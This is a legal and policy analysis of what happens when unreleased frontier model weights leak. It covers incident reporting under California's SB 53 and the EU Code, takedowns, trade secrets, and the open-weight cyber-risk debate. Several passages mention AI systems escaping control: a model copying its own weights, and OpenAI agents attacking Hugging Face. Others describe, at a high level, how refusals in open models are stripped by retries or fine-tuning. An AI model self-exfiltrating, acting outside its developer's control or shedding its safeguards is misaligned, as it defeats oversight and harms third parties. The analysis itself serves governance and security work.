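The developer should save its access logs before changing anything. Samwald and colleagues warn in the Code that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory learns of it. The developer can then disable download links, replace passwords and access tokens, and check the leaked copy for a recipient's watermark. Until it knows how the weights got out, it should assume that its other models could get out the same way.

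The developer should also record when it learned each fact, because the deadlines in both California and the EU run from discovery. This rewards poor monitoring, since a company that takes a month to notice a leak gets the same number of days to report it as one that notices in an hour. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later.

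### When California requires a report

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Accessing, modifying or exfiltrating (removing) model weights without authorisation qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text in AGORA. Under the enacted text, the developer has 15 days from discovering the incident, although a California Assembly committee analysis of the bill described the period as running from the incident itself.

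Under the act, a leak that injures nobody needs no report, however valuable the model. The act also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, including property damage above $1 billion, but that harm must come from something the model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. The lost value of the weights and a fall in the company's share price don't qualify.

If a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Suppose a developer learns that a violent group has downloaded its leaked weights and is planning an attack. A responsible developer would call the police, but the 24-hour duty doesn't yet apply, because a leak isn't a critical safety incident until it "results in" injury. The act tells courts to interpret it liberally, but they would struggle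 to read "results in" as "might result in".

The act's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition that also covers damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it doesn't expand what the company must report.

A large developer can also widen its own duties through its framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If it promises there to report every confirmed leak, it must do so. Other laws may apply. For example, US securities rules generally require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

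### When the EU requires a report

Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into fixed deadlines for signatories, several of them shorter than California's:

| What happened | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A leak with no further harm | No report | 5 days, if the leak counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
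| A death | 15 days | 10 days |
| A serious injury | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious damage to property | No report, unless it came from a catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No report, unless it caused injury or came from a catastrophic risk | 2 days |

California's 24-hour rule can apply in addition to these deadlines. In the EU, a leak that later contributes to a death can require both the five-day and the ten-day report, though a signatory can combine similar incidents.

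The Code lists "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. But it requires a report only if the model's "involvement" led to the breach, directly or indirectly, or if the signatory suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did. That wording fits a model that hacks its way out of a test environment, but it fits theft by a person poorly, because the stolen model plays no part in causing the theft.

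The Code's glossary supports a wider reading. It defines exfiltration as access to weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself "and/or an unauthorised actor". If theft by people never counted, there would have been little reason to include the second group. But even this definition leaves some leaks in doubt:

| How the weights got out | Does it fit the glossary's definition? | Is a five-day report due? |
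|---|---|---|
| The model copied its own weights | Yes | Yes |
| A hacker used a stolen login | Yes | Probably |
| A customer's employee uploaded the files | Only if "unauthorised" covers someone who misuses permitted access | Unclear |
| An engineer made a download page public by mistake | Probably not | Probably not |

The leak of Mistral's Miqu would fall in the third row, and so would the LLaMA leak if the leaker was an approved researcher.

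A second problem is that the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several harms. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, a law firm's summary, lists these harms as death, serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. A security breach is not on the list. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so a signatory could argue that a leak isn't a serious incident until it leads to one of those harms.

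The AI Office's stronger reply would be that the Code lists exfiltration separately, with its own deadline, and that this entry would have almost no effect if every leak had to cause some other listed harm first. The Office could also argue that the theft is itself serious harm to the developer's property. That argument is reasonable for a company that sells access to a private model, but weak for a developer that was about to give the files away.

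Official guidance doesn't resolve the question. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate duty on general-purpose models. Commentators disagreed even about the attack on Hugging Face, in which the models' involvement was obvious. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the Act required it to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

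A signatory should report a confirmed leak within five days even if it doubts that it has to. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The first version can be short, covering what the developer knows of the dates, the harm, the chain of events and its own response. The full analysis of causes comes later. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

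The AI Office may learn of a leak even if the developer doesn't report it. Signatories must reassess their framework if they have reason to believe that its adequacy, or their compliance with it, has been materially undermined, and a leak will often give them that reason. The reassessment must cover any failures to follow the framework. If the developer updates the framework as a result, the AI Office receives the new version with a list of what changed and why. The office also makes its own inquiries. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

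### What takedown notices can achieve

A takedown notice is a request that a website remove particular files. It works best in the first hours after a release. If, for illustration, a single copy became two after six hours and the number kept doubling at that rate, there would be four copies after 12 hours and 256 after two days. Removing even some of the copies makes the model harder for casual users to find and gives the developer time to warn people who could be at risk.

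Notices work badly against renamed or altered copies because somebody has to find and report each one. Hosts also enforce their own rules unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

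Weights are even harder to remove from file-sharing networks, some of which now exist specifically to preserve models. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes a members-only site that shares open models by torrent. Members earn four times the normal credit for sharing a model when only one copy remains, so the site gives the largest rewards for keeping files that a takedown campaign has nearly eliminated. At the end of November, its public catalogue had only 33 entries, totalling about 936 gigabytes, and the original repositories were all still online. Another site, Pirate Face, advertises links that "can never be taken down" (*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*). That is an exaggeration, because a torrent stops working when nobody shares a complete copy any more, but a developer can't make that happen.

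Both sites show that the tools and volunteers for keeping a leaked model online already exist, though neither site appears to specialise in stolen models.

### Copyright and trade secrets

In the United States, the usual takedown procedure covers only copyright, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights. One argument against protection is that copyright requires a human author's creative choices, while an automatic process sets each weight. The Supreme Court also held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort and expense alone are not enough for copyright. Developers can respond that people choose the training data, design the model and steer its training. They can also compare weights to compiled software, which is a list of numbers that copyright does protect. But a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes a human-readable version of the weights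 first.

Hosts often remove files without deciding whether copyright covers the weights, because removal protects them from liability. If the uploader sends a formal counter-notice, the host generally restores the files within 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues. An American developer would normally have to apply to register its copyright before suing, and the Copyright Office could refuse on the ground that no human wrote the weights. A developer that planned to publish the weights in three weeks might reasonably decide not to sue.

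Trade-secret law fits better before a leak. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished weights easily meet the first condition, and the controls the Code requires are good evidence of the second. The developer can sue the person who leaked the weights and, in some cases, people who knowingly used them. A customer or tester that broke a confidentiality agreement is also liable under the contract.

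Information can lose trade-secret protection if it becomes widely known. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeal court lifted an order against a man who had republished code for unlocking DVDs, because the code had probably spread too widely to remain secret. The court added that a brief or obscure posting doesn't necessarily destroy a secret, which is another reason to act within hours. The American copyright takedown procedure doesn't cover trade secrets, so a trade-secret notice relies mostly on the host's own rules. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets people report any illegal content to a host, so a developer there doesn't have to rely on copyright.

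Damages are unlikely to make up for the loss. A developer that was about to publish the weights for free has mainly lost a few weeks' head start, and a court would probably value the secret on that basis. An individual leaker may be unable to pay even that amount.

### Whether a leak ends the duty to secure the weights

Read literally, the Code ends a signatory's security duty when a leak occurs. The duty lasts until the parameters "are made publicly available for download", and the Code doesn't specify who has to make them available.

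Other parts of the Code support the opposite reading. It mentions "making the model parameters publicly available for download" as one way to give evaluators access, and suggests not doing so at first as a possible safety measure. Both phrases describe a signatory's own decision, but the exemption for weaker models covers any model inferior to one whose parameters simply "are" publicly available. This difference in wording suggests a solution to the earlier difficulty about leaked models, since a leak could count under the exemption without ending the duty of the developer whose model leaked.

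The Code's rule for resolving doubts is to read each commitment in light of its purpose, which is to limit systemic risk. Signatories recognise that this is particularly important because AI develops so quickly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another of the Code's commitments using similar methods, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, proportionality and the principle that a rule should remain effective.

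The purpose of the security duty mostly favours continuing it after a leak, because ending it would reward carelessness. But once a full copy is circulating widely, securing the developer's own copy of the same files protects almost nobody, and proportionality suggests that the AI Office shouldn't demand much security for that copy. The best reading is probably that a leak doesn't end the duty automatically but can reduce what counts as appropriate security for the leaked version.

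On either reading, the developer must keep protecting every version that has not leaked. If only quantised copies leak, as happened with Miqu, the parameters of the 16-bit original are still private, so the duty still covers them. It also covers an unreleased version tuned for biology or a more capable successor. Even if the duty ended for the leaked version, that would not excuse a failure that happened before the leak.

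Under California's act, leaked weights most likely still count as unreleased. The act requires developers to describe how they prevent unauthorised transfers, and it would be odd if a successful unauthorised transfer cancelled the commitments in that description. A leak also doesn't trigger the transparency report, because the developer hasn't made the model available to anyone and so hasn't deployed it.

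### Reassessing the risk

The work needed for the new risk assessment depends mainly on which version leaked. If it is the one the developer planned to publish, the existing assessment should already assume that anyone can download the model and train away its refusals, so most of the findings will still hold. If the leaked version had no safeguards, or came from an experiment in biology or hacking, the developer may never have assessed the risks of releasing it.

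The developer can't repair copies that others hold, but it can help the people those copies might affect. The Code suggests offering tools to reduce the risk. If the model is good at hacking, the developer could give security teams free access to it so they can find flaws in their own software before attackers do. It could also warn the makers of any programs the model broke into during testing.

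### A leak three weeks before publication

Suppose a large company has signed the Code and trained a model above both compute thresholds, and no stronger open model is available. It plans to publish the model on day 21. On day 0, a Monday, it confirms that a hacker has stolen the final version and shared it by torrent. Nobody has been hurt. Outside evaluators started work two weeks earlier and need 20 business days, the period the Code suggests for most tests, so they will finish on day 14.

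| Day | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No report, but public statements about the company's security must not mislead | The five-day period starts |
| 5 | Nothing due | Initial incident report, on the cautious reading |
| 14 | Nothing due | The tests end, and the company can complete its risk assessment |
| 21 | Transparency report, with summaries of the risk assessments | Model Report, or an interim version if the AI Office allows a delay |
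| 33 | Nothing due | Progress report, if the incident is unresolved |
| 42 | Nothing due | Full Model Report, if the company used the whole delay |

The progress report is due four weeks after the initial one, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The signatory doesn't have to recover every copy of the weights, which would be impossible.

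An injury would add deadlines. If the company learns on day 8 that somebody has died because of the leak, the EU report on the death is due by day 18 and the California report by day 23. If more people are in imminent danger, California requires the company to alert a suitable authority by day 9.

### Bringing publication forward

The company may want to publish at once. People are already downloading the model from strangers, and an official release would give them a copy they can verify. It would also let the company explain the model's limits and get credit for it, which was part of what Mistral asked for after the Miqu leak.

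A signatory of the EU Code can't lawfully do this on day 1 if it relies on the Code to comply with the AI Act. It must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Even an interim Model Report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, so the company can postpone some of the paperwork but not the assessment. In this example, the earliest lawful date is day 14, a week ahead of the plan, and only if the results are good.

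The company can argue in its risk assessment that publishing adds little risk because the model is already out, but it can't skip the assessment on those grounds. In the first few days, the argument is also weaker than it sounds. A torrent of a one-terabyte file may reach only a few hundred people, while an official release would put the model on major hosting services, where many more would use it.

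California has no general rule that a developer must finish its assessment before publishing a model. Whether it must do so depends on its own framework, which has to describe how the company reviews assessments when deciding to deploy a model. If the framework commits the company to finishing the assessment first, publishing early breaks the law, but if it contains an exception for leaks, the company could publish on day 1 along with a transparency report on the work done so far. The exception is much easier to defend if the company wrote it before the leak. It would help only in California, though, because uploading a model to a site open to European users also counts as placing it on the EU market.

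## Whether it is worth guarding weights that will be given away

An open-weight developer covered by these rules pays to keep its weights secret and then gives them to everyone. That makes sense only if the time before publication is useful. In that time, the developer can find a danger, change the model or cancel the release, and security teams can prepare for what the model can do. Critics can reply that many developers will release their models regardless of what they find, so they must spend heavily to protect a secret that lasts a few weeks.

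### Options that end with publication

Under Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, a signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. To decide this under Measure 4.1, the signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one that its own model hasn't reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or people get around its safeguards.

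If the risks are too high, the signatory can keep the model off the market, restrict it through its licence, withdraw or recall it, or add safeguards and assess it again. A company that serves its model through an interface can still do most of this after launch, but an open-weight developer can do almost nothing useful after publication. The main argument for the duty to secure unreleased weights is that a leak ends the developer's options early.

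Measure 4.2 also weakens the claim that a developer certain to publish its weights has nothing to protect. A signatory that would publish them regardless of its test results isn't making the decision the Code requires. A company bound only by California's law could commit in advance to publishing, unless its own framework rules that out.

Plans can also change for commercial reasons. Meta had published weights since Llama 2, but it launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. If Meta had guarded that model loosely because it usually publishes weights, it might have lost the option to keep the model closed.

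The risk of sabotage is a separate reason to guard the weights, and it applies even if no test result would have changed the release.

### Which safeguards survive a download

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and that suit the way the developer plans to release the model. Several of its examples work only while the developer controls the weights:

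| Safeguard | While the weights are private | Once anyone can download them |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Works | Lasts until somebody retrains the model on similar material |
| Screening what users send and receive | Works | Works only if the user chooses to run it |
| Training the model to refuse | Stops many requests | Users can train it away |
| Staged access, including withholding the weights at first | Works | Has ended |
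| Tools that help others reduce the risk | Work | Still work |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that anyone who has a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the institute got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Its American counterpart, CAISI, warned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust.

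*TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for tampering, cites research in which a few harmful training examples were enough to suppress refusals. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. Researchers have tried to build models that resist retraining, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found these defences easy to break.

Filtering the training data works better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats before training produced models that resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. For the paper's 6.9-billion-parameter models, that much fine-tuning takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or three and a half hours on one chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second. An attacker could easily afford more computing but might have difficulty collecting more of the right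 text. Filtering also doesn't stop users from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

The developer has to add the longest-lasting safeguard before training. A developer that discovers a problem two weeks before launch can add refusals, but downloaders will remove them. Its other options are to retrain the model, delay the release or cancel it, and guarding the weights for those two weeks does much more good if the developer is willing to consider them.

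### Models that developers held back or changed

OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models twice in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave as a reason that weights cannot be taken back once they are published.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a clearer case. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen safeguards. A few partners got early access. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

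Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Its download page for *GLM-5.3* says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Testing before publication is meant to catch unexpected gains like this one.

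The two-week delay gave Zhipu's partners a head start that a leak on the first day would have taken away, but it didn't produce lasting safeguards. After Zhipu published the weights, Anthropic reported in September that simple techniques had defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, but its result fits what the government institutes found about other open models.

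Moonshot cut hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more durable change because a user who wants the skill back has to retrain the model, not just remove refusals. UK AISI / CAISI published their assessment of the earlier Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, and its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying. Moonshot still published the weights later, TechInformed reported. But the same tests put Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models, so a more worrying result might have stopped the release.

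None of these delays ended in a cancelled release. Companies rarely announce models they decide not to publish, so cancellations are harder to see, but the known cases suggest that testing is more likely to change a model or its release date than to stop the release.

### Costs and who pays them

No public figures show what these controls cost an open-weight developer. As an illustration, 20 security staff at $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold and 12.5% for the start-up with $40 million in the earlier example.

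California's revenue test answers this objection by sparing start-ups. The EU's Code lets small and medium-sized companies write shorter reports, but they must still plan for the same list of attackers. The exemption for weaker models helps most of these companies more. However, a small laboratory that briefly has the best open model in the world doesn't qualify for that exemption, and may be the hardest hit by the cost.

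The short time before release is a weaker reason not to guard the weights than it first appears. Moonshot served Kimi K3 from 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, only 11 days later, but a thief could also have taken the files during the final weeks of training. A developer can phase in the controls to avoid paying for full protection from the first day, and can reuse most of them for its next model.

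Strict security can also hinder the testing that makes the delay worthwhile. Kimi K3's hosting setup, for example, limited the British and American institutes to selected tests. Suppose a developer's own tests catch half of all dangerous models, and the chance of a leak before the tests finish is 1%. It would then stop 49.5% of dangerous releases (50% × 99%). If giving outside testers the files raised the catch rate to 60% and the chance of a leak to 3%, the developer would stop 58.2% (60% × 97%), so sharing would be worth the extra risk.

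In the earlier example with 4,000 recipients, the chance of a leak was 98%, so the developer would stop only 1.2% of dangerous releases even with a catch rate of 60%. A duty to secure weights would defeat its own purpose if it prevented all early sharing, but sharing them the way Meta did with LLaMA would defeat that purpose too.

### An expected-value comparison

A simple formula brings these arguments together:

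net benefit of guarding = p × r × H − C

Here p is the chance that testing changes the release decision, r is how much the controls reduce the chance of a leak before that decision, H is the harm that the changed decision avoids, and C is the cost of the controls. Suppose p is 10%, the controls cut the chance of a leak from 6% to 1% (so r is 5 percentage points), H is $1 billion and C is $5 million. The expected benefit is 10% × 5% × $1 billion, or $5 million, so guarding the weights breaks even.

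These numbers are invented, so the table shows how the result changes when each one varies and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Less favourable value | Net benefit | More favourable value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testing changes the decision | 1% | −$4.5 million | 30% | +$10 million |
| Reduction in the chance of a leak | 1 point | −$4 million | 20 points | +$15 million |
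| Harm avoided | $10 million | −$5 million | $100 billion | +$495 million |
| Cost of the controls | $20 million | −$15 million | $1 million | +$4 million |

The result depends most on the estimate of harm, H. Doubling p, r or H has the same effect on the expected benefit, but plausible estimates of H span a factor of 10,000, while the other ranges in the table span a factor of 20 or 30. The exception is a developer that would publish the weights regardless of what it found. For that developer p is zero, so this part of the benefit is also zero, however dangerous the model is.

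The relevant harm is only what the model adds to the tools attackers already have. After the LLaMA leak, Vipul Ved Prakash, the chief executive of the AI company Together, told VentureBeat that spammers wouldn't use such models because they had much cheaper methods. If a developer cancels a release, the harm it avoids also lasts only until somebody else publishes an equally capable model:

harm avoided = extra harm per month × months until another open model catches up

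At $200 million of harm avoided per month, a five-month lead gives the $1 billion used above. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so five months is reasonable for a model that matches the closed frontier. The lead can be much shorter for a model only slightly better than other open ones. GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 29 days after Kimi K3's launch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. With a one-month lead, the harm avoided falls to $200 million, and guarding the weights results in a net loss of $4 million.

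The formula leaves out two benefits that don't depend on changing the release decision. If defenders could use the weeks before publication to prevent $20 million of damage, protecting that head start adds about $0.9 million (90% × 5% × $20 million). Preventing sabotage could add another $5 million if the controls reduce the chance of publishing a hidden flaw by one in 1,000 and the flaw would cause $5 billion of damage.

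The formula also adds up costs and benefits for everyone, but the developer pays for the controls while other people suffer most of the harm from a leak. A company that sells access to its model would lose revenue if the weights leaked, so it has good reason to protect them even without a law. An open-weight developer would lose mainly a few weeks' head start. Left to decide for itself, it would therefore provide too little security whenever the potential harm is large, which is the best argument for a legal duty to secure the weights.

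### The 2026 dispute over open models and cyberattacks

Developers and researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about how large that harm is. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter opposing a potential ban on Chinese open models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argues against a ban on the grounds that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Microsoft lists Meta, Google, Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Anthropic.

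The letter is about whether companies may publish weights, and it doesn't oppose protecting them before release. It also warns that closed models can be breached. A company can support open weights and still worry about particular models, as OpenAI does. On 17 August, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably make the threat grow significantly faster, and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page.

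The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argued that wide access can help defenders more than attackers, because defenders are far more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their own software before release. If he is right, withholding a model could do more harm than publishing it, and H would be negative.

But if the weights leak before they are published, criminals can use them at once, while a bank or hospital will probably wait for a version it can use legally and verify. So even someone who fully accepts Saxe's argument has a reason to guard the weights until the official release.

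In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model capable of hacking, had accidentally become public in April. He expected more attacks, but thought the increase would look like an acceleration, not a sudden change in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release.

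Lambert became less confident after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures later that month, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted to being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for instance, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

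Tests confirm that the capability is real but incomplete. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The October disclosures are harder to interpret because Lambert's account doesn't separate what open models contributed from what closed ones did, and because a disclosure can mean that a defender found the flaw first. So far the evidence fits his idea of an acceleration better than it fits a sudden disaster, but an acceleration could still cost hundreds of millions of dollars a month.

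Some arguments for open models don't depend on cyberattacks. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest one is preventing a concentration of power. Securing the weights for a few weeks before publication doesn't weaken that argument.

Although GLM-5.3 was at the centre of this dispute, it may have been below both compute thresholds. With 40 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold and ten times that many to reach California's. The EU figure alone is 2.7 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Unless its later training used an unusual amount of computing, neither rule automatically required Zhipu to protect the weights. The European Commission could designate such a model because of its capabilities, but if it acted only after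 seeing what people did with the published weights, a duty to protect them would come too late.
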